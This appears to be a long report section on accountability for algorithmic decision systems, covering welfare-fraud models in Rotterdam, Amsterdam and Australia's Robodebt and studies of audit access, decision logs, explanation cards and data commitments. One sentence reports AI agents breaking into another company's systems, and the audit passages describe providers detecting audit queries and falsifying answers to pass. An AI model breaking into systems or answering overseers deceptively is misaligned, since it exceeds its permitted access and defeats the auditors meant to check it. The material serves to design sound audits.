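Pepita Ceelie, who is 61 and chronically ill, was investigated in 2021 after the algorithm selected her. Investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. She later typed her details into the journalists' reconstruction of the model. Her score started at 0.35, the value for an average person, and ended at 0.64, rising when she entered that she was a woman, had a son and was divorced. Researchers recommend this kind of explanation, but Ceelie got it from journalists, two years too late for it to help her.

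The city accused a man the article calls Oran of fraud over a loan from a relative and decided to withhold €6,000 from his benefits. He asked for his risk scores and received them about five months later. They were high, but he also learned that the algorithm had not selected him. Officials had chosen him as part of a check on single men. In June 2021, after two appeals, he cleared his name and got his money back.

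Oran needed to know about the whole process, because an explanation of his score alone would have suggested the wrong cause. He was disputing the loan, and it took a court to reverse the decision.

### Amsterdam tries to do it openly

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model was of a type designed to be readable, and none of its 15 inputs was gender, nationality or age. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city supplied them immediately.

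The city could not legally share applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This protected privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign of tampering and suggest that similar arrangements could work elsewhere.

The city first tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

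| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, then reweighted the training records until the gap between the groups nearly disappeared.

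In the summer of 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. In November the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found enormous bias very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it.

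An official who expected to have to answer to the city council saw the evidence and stopped Smart Check, which is close to what accountability is supposed to achieve. The decisive evidence came from comparing flags with outcomes, and nobody could have got it by reading the model. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register described Smart Check as fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications. The city had test results to support these claims, but the pilot did not bear them out, which shows that an honest disclosure can still be wrong about how a system will perform.

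Openness also gave the people affected little influence over whether the experiment went ahead. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued for another 20 months and spent roughly €500,000, according to the Pulitzer Center article on Amsterdam. It then went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

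### Robodebt: a rule anyone could understand

Australia's Robodebt, a harmful system with a simple, known rule, lasted more than four years, which suggests that opacity is not the main obstacle to accountability. From 2015, the government looked for welfare overpayments by averaging people's yearly income from tax records across the year and comparing the result with what they had reported. As The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains, this assumed steady earnings, which many casual workers and students do not have.

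Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stops work and claims benefits. She truthfully reports no income for the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government would then demand money back from her.

This calculation has no hidden weights and no training data, and a set of payslips is enough to refute it. Tribunals rejected it in numerous cases, and oversight agencies held several inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019,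 the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The next government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The victims reached an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, and a public inquiry reported in 2023.

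Here the first three links of the accountability chain held, because the tribunals received the information, understood it and judged the method to be wrong. But a person who won her case cleared only her own debt, and the department kept using the method against others. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice questioning whether the scheme was legal. Publishing that advice early would probably have done more good than publishing any code.

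The system's simplicity helped the people who appealed. They would have found it much harder to show what was wrong if a neural network had produced the debts.

### The cases side by side

| Case | System disclosure | Training data | Individual explanation | Body with power to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | General guide; weights secret | No | Scores and 21 answers | State supreme court | Sentence stood; warnings required |
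| Houston | General description; code secret | No | Score that nobody could reproduce | Federal court | Settlement barred dismissals over untestable scores |
| SyRI | Law public; risk models secret | No | Notice of a risk report, on request | Dutch court | Law struck down |
| Rotterdam | Code and model, to journalists | Leaked, without outcomes | Scores, to one man who asked | City government, after an auditor's report | Paused in 2021 |
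| Amsterdam | Code and model, to journalists | Totals only | Readable model | City government | Pilot ended in 2023 |
| Robodebt | Simple rule | None used | Averaging could be checked against payslips | Tribunals for single debts; Federal Court for the scheme | Ended after more than four years |

The amount of technical disclosure does not predict the outcome. Courts acted against SyRI and Houston's scores while the models were still secret, and Rotterdam paused its system before any outsider had obtained the model. In each case, someone with authority decided that a public body could not keep using a system it was unable to justify.

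Fewer people got a wrong decision about themselves reversed. Oran did, without relying on his score. In these cases, only Robodebt's victims won by challenging the calculation itself, which anyone could follow.

### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample of high-risk systems. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and chose Rotterdam largely because it was willing to hand over its model. Amsterdam was forthcoming because it was proud of its work. The authorities that refused may have had worse systems, or similar systems and more cautious lawyers, but outsiders cannot tell which.

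Lawsuits are also a selected sample. The Houston lawsuit was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed at about the same time (Education Week, 2017). Judge Smith's ruling discusses three from Florida and Tennessee, in which teachers argued mainly that the scores were irrational or unfairly applied, and lost. Anyone who knows only the Houston case will overestimate the teachers' chances. The Houston plaintiffs also had the support of a union with more than 6,100 members, and few people who are refused a loan have comparable support.

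Selection can also hide successes. If a bank explains a refusal, notices a mistake and approves the loan, no judge or journalist writes about it. A system that works well also attracts little attention. Published cases therefore cannot be used to calculate how often disclosure leads to a correction.

Private companies are largely missing from the record, apart from disputes such as Dun & Bradstreet and the audits that New York employers choose to publish under Local Law 144. Freedom of information laws and the constitutional right to due process, on which the Houston teachers relied, generally bind only public bodies, so an applicant refused by a private American bank could not make the teachers' argument.

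## Feasibility studies: what disclosure duties can realistically require

A person turned down by a private bank will usually need a regulator or auditor to examine the bank's AI system for them. Researchers use feasibility studies to work out what such an examiner could find with a given kind of access, and what records companies would have to keep. These studies can show that a check is possible and roughly what it requires. But researchers mostly try their checks on small models or only describe them on paper, so the studies are weak evidence of how well regulators and companies would carry out the checks.

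### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an examiner can only send queries and read the outputs. With white-box access, an examiner can inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results. The table extends this classification to outcome records and interviews with staff.

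| Access | Faults an examiner can find | Faults that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Missing tests; a badly chosen target; unexplained design choices | Anything the provider left out or got wrong |
| Queries | Different results for near-identical applicants; gaps in approval rates | Rare failures; false answers given to the examiner |
| Outcome records | Unequal error rates; staff who confirm every score | The cause of the errors |
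| Model internals | Reliance on stand-ins for race or sex; hidden triggers | Misuse of the score by staff |
| Training data | Missing groups; wrong labels; unlawful sources | How the finished model uses the data |
| Staff | Undocumented habits; warnings that managers ignored | Whatever staff do not know or will not admit |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. An examiner may find faults by querying a system, but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and so cannot rule out further faults. The examiner also cannot tell from queries which part of the system is at fault. If a bank combines a risk model with a rule from its sales department, the examiner sees only the combined decision.

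*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because queries provide concrete evidence about it and reduce some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum level of access may not be sufficient. The article's claim that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is less convincing, because a provider that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from those sent by its customers' applications.

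A provider may be able to pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an auditor sends 400 queries, half for each of two groups. A provider whose gap in approval rates is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. The researchers propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The provider would then have to falsify many more answers, which would make the fraud easier to detect.

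An audit cannot stop a provider from replacing the model afterward. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that a larger audit and a stricter limit reduce the possible unfairness afterward but do not eliminate it. Regulators therefore also need records of real decisions made after the audit.

### When internals matter, and when more data would do

How much access examiners need depends on the fault they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information each received. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 typically cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

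In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different person. An auditor who saw only the decision did no better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, average performance rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the raw score, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input, while the layer between them added almost nothing.

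In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The first of these experiments gives the claim some support for measuring gaps between groups, but the second is evidence against it when the provider may be dishonest.

Access to a model's internals also does not guarantee a reliable audit. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained to recognise but only 0.67 on other kinds. The audited models in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the researchers could train the auditors on more than a thousand models whose faults they already knew, an advantage a regulator would seldom have.

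Query audits also need more queries than regulators might expect. Suppose a bank approves about half of each of two groups. With 200 queries per group, the estimated gap in approval rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 5,000 queries per group. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies audits that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Letting the auditor see scores as well as decisions could save many queries, but the audit often ended without an answer when the true gap was close to the legal limit.

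Developers of the most advanced models have begun to give outside evaluators more than the ability to query a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Access after an accident can be much narrower. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

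### The bank must explain, but the supplier has the evidence

Firms other than the bank and the model's supplier may provide the data or run the servers behind a decision. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that nobody sees all of a complex system. Yet the law usually requires one of these firms, the deployer, to explain the decision.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical financial adviser whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm can check its instructions to the assistant, the documents the assistant retrieved and the log of its actions. Only the model's provider can check whether someone corrupted the training data. An outside regulator may start with only the harmful advice. Each of the three could investigate competently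 and still miss the cause, and there is no standard procedure for the provider to hand over its evidence.

For an ordinary credit model, the bank could solve much of this by contract, requiring the supplier to announce every update, keep old versions, provide the material for explanations and answer questions by a deadline. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small lender may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. The law could help by putting these duties directly on the supplier. The AI Act partly does this by requiring instructions for use, with the qualifications described earlier.

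### Logs that allow someone to reconstruct a decision

Many companies do keep logs, but with the wrong contents. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that they often record what went into an AI service and what came out, without the settings that shaped the result. To reconstruct a loan refusal, an investigator would need:

- the applicant's data as the system received them, and where each item came from;
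- the version of the model and, for a language model, its instructions and any documents it retrieved;
- the score, the cut-off and any rules applied afterwards;
- what the employee saw, decided and wrote down.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant in March, the supplier updates the model in June, and she complains in September. If the bank runs her application through the new model and gets an approval, it cannot tell whether the old model was wrong or merely different. It needs the March version, or at least a full record of the March result. A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so the bank should save the original output.

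Storage is cheap. If each record takes 10 kilobytes, 100,000 applications need about one gigabyte. Keeping old models in working order and protecting a large file of people's debts and incomes both cost more.

The main technical weakness is that a supplier may change a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version was running as an open problem for investigators who can only query the model. The bank might also alter its own log after a complaint. One defence is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from its contents. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The bank could still hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, unless it regularly deposits the latest hash with an independent party.

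### Error rates for each group

When a lender publishes error rates for different groups, the kind of error matters as much as the total. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes per 100 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, it wrongly refuses 5 people and wrongly approves 15, while in the second it wrongly refuses 15 and wrongly approves 5. The overall error rates are the same, but applicants in the second neighbourhood are three times as likely to be refused a loan they would have repaid.

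Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so to measure wrongful refusals a bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its standard and track whether they repay. If it lent €5,000 each to 100 people with a 12% risk of default, it should expect about 12 defaults and a loss of up to €60,000, before interest and recoveries. Some borrowers would end up with debts they could not pay, and consumer law may limit such lending. Without such an experiment, published figures for wrongful refusals are estimates, and the bank should describe how it made them.

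Rates for very small groups are unreliable and could identify someone, so a regulator could combine several years of records or examine the individual cases instead.

### Close calls and wrong data

A lender could check for predictive multiplicity by running each application through a set of equally accurate comparison models. Usually only the supplier has the training data and code needed to build them, but it could deliver the comparison models with the main model.

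If 20 randomly chosen comparison models all agree with the refusal, up to 14% of the alternatives could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 models, that figure falls to 3%. Training 100 models takes moments if each has three weights, but training even 20 large language models would be prohibitively expensive.

The check would fail if the supplier chose comparison models nearly identical to the original, so a regulator would need to approve the selection method before anyone saw the results. The bank would also need a rule for cases where the models disagree, such as a full review by an employee who does not see the score. Otherwise, the bank could record the disagreement without acting on it.

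Correcting wrong input data is the simplest of these duties. The bank shows the applicant the values it used, she corrects them with evidence, and the bank runs the same version of the model again. Most of the cost is in checking her evidence. The correction must also reach the source, because if a credit agency keeps a namesake's court judgment in her file, the next lender will repeat the mistake. She can recognise a wrong income more easily than a wrong "stability index" that the software calculated from ten other facts, so the bank has to show her those facts too.

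### An explanation card for a refused loan

An explanation card adds a statement of how far an explanation holds. Günther and colleagues built one for a decision tree trained on old German credit records. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would end there. The card adds four things:

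- The advice holds for any amount of savings above 100 marks, as long as she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her might lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

Few people would guess that opening a checking account could lead the bank to refuse them the loan. The warning could save this applicant a wasted application. It also reveals a strange feature of the model that a supervisor could ask the bank to justify.

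The range of values matters mathematically too. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative, even for a very complex model, if the bank also guarantees either a region around the counterfactual in which everyone gets the loan or a region around the applicant in which the same change would get everyone the loan.

The bank or its supplier has to do extra analysis for each card, though software can put the results into a text template. A decision tree's branches show the region directly. A neural network might require testing thousands of nearby points, and the tests could still miss a small pocket of refusals between them.

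The region may also be too small to be useful, but the card at least shows this. For a doctor using SHAP, Günther and colleagues designed a different card, with a chart of how far the prediction could move if the patient's age changed. When the band on the chart is wide, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP value for age as the effect of getting older.

Nobody has yet tested the cards on users, so it is unknown whether applicants would understand them or become too confident in them. A card also does not show whether the refusal was right. The cards may be most useful between companies: Günther and colleagues suggest that suppliers provide them to banks under the AI Act's transparency rules, so that banks could use them to write their explanations to applicants.

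### Turning the AI Act into checks

The AI Act calls for "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently" representative data, but an examiner needs more definite criteria. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into 11 groups and attaches two kinds of check to them. Controls cover the organisation's practices, such as whether it keeps logs that reveal tampering or lets a person override the system. Tests measure the system's behaviour, such as its calibration, meaning whether about 14 of every 100 borrowers with a predicted 14% risk of default go on to default.

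Such a list would help a small regulator plan an inspection and compare companies. But the checks for oversight and robustness have no pass mark. An examiner who finds that 18 borrowers defaulted instead of 14 still has to decide whether the model is good enough. A company can also satisfy many of the controls with a well-written procedure that its staff ignore. Buscemi and colleagues offer the list as a reference and do not claim it is complete.

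European standards are supposed to fill in more of the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, were still writing them in October 2026, according to Günther and colleagues. Once the EU publishes the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. A vague standard would therefore give companies legal protection for weak practices. The delay to the high-risk rules leaves time for the standards to specify log contents and error measures.

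### Showing secrets only to a regulator

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which a trusted body sees everything relevant and must keep it confidential. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, argues that the AI Act largely adopts this idea. National authorities can access documents, data and code, and can carry out unannounced inspections. The private bodies that certify some products have less access, because lawmakers removed source code from the material these bodies may see.

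A company can give auditors confidential access without its data leaving its computers. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop tests on an imitation of the model and data, then send them to be run on the real ones. The auditor has to trust whoever runs the tests, as the journalists did when they tested Amsterdam's welfare model. A secure room at the company gives the auditor more control but requires more staff time and travel.

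Söderlund says qualified transparency requires an oversight body with technical and social expertise, independence, and the power to impose penalties. She doubts that every country will pay for such a body, since many data protection authorities have lacked the money to enforce the GDPR.

Confidentiality also makes the regulator harder to hold to account. Pasquale's example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigated whether Google had manipulated its search results. The agency closed the case despite a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over similar allegations. Outsiders cannot judge which authority was right if they never see the reasoning. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its findings, its methods and what it had access to, without releasing the company's code or data.

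### Who the secrecy serves

Cofone and Strandburg treat opacity as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf can pursue their own interests unobserved. In their account, the public is the principal, and the organisations that build and use decision systems are its agents. Cofone and Strandburg want large disparities in error rates to trigger further disclosure.

Their hiring example shows how the interests can diverge. An employer with more good candidates than jobs loses little by rejecting a qualified woman, but every bad hire hurts it. It may therefore tolerate a tool that wrongly rejects many women, although this harms the women and society. The tool's error rates would reveal this pattern even if its code stayed secret. Further disclosure would then come in stages, first in general terms and, if necessary, in detail to an auditor, agency or court.

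Lawmakers can require a private bank to justify harmful errors without accepting that it is anyone's agent, so the proposal can survive the objection a bank might raise that it works for its shareholders and not for the public. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large a disparity triggers the next stage.

Among other practical objections, companies argue that competitors will copy disclosed systems and leave nobody with a reason to improve them. Cofone and Strandburg accept this concern for accurate and expensive systems, though regulators can examine those in private and companies can partly protect them with patents. They see little reason to protect an inaccurate system, since it contains few valuable ideas and competitors might improve it.

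Companies also warn that applicants will game a disclosed system, but this is mainly a danger when the system relies on poor measures. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, a charity that wants committed staff could look for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, which few uncommitted people would do to get a job. A single ten-hour stint would be much easier to fake. Disclosure can still ruin an accurate measure. Police can identify gang members by watching a secret meeting place, but only until the gang learns it is being watched and moves. In such cases a confidential review makes more sense than publication.

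The remaining objection is cost, especially when nobody has calculated the error rates. Cofone and Strandburg answer that the developer already has test data, and that an organisation that doesn't know how often its system is wrong should not use it for important decisions. This argument is persuasive for a large supplier, which can spread the cost over many customers. A small lender can reasonably say that it has too few loans to calculate reliable rates on its own. The supplier could pool results from several lenders, provided it also shows separate figures for each lender that has enough loans.

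### Checking claims about training data

A provider may claim that it never used a certain file or that it removed someone's record. An examiner can seldom tell from the finished model whether such a claim is true, so they need evidence from the time of training.

The owner of a data set can plant marker records in it. Suppose a credit agency invents 1,000 equally plausible borrowers, picks one at random and adds it to a file. If a lender's model later shows stronger signs of training on that record than on any of the other 999, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 1,000. But a single record usually leaves a faint trace, as the experiments with OLMo 2 showed, so the agency would need many markers or many copies. Too many invented borrowers would make the data less accurate, and a developer might find and delete them.

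Cryptographic commitments let an honest provider prove its claim about the training data. Before training, the provider gives the regulator a hash of the data file. Changing one record would produce a different hash, so the provider cannot later present a cleaner file as the original. If it arranges the hashes of individual records in a tree, it can prove that one borrower's record is among 100,000 by revealing about 17 hashes and nobody else's data. If it also sorts the records by a code for each borrower, it can prove that a record is absent by showing the two neighbouring records that would come just before and after it, though the regulator would have to check the sorting.

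The commitment does not prove that the records are true or that the provider trained the model on them. For a small credit model, the regulator could repeat the training with the same data, code and seed, and compare the results. Godinot and colleagues cite zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove, without revealing the data, that it trained a decision tree fairly. They note that such methods usually need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation.

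On-site inspectors can check some things that cryptography cannot. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities. At a bank, inspectors could check that the data file matches its hash, ask staff how they labelled the records, and compare a sample of the records with the original loan contracts. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time. It would be harder to find a second data set that the bank had not declared, because inspectors would depend on purchase records, server logs and employees willing to talk.
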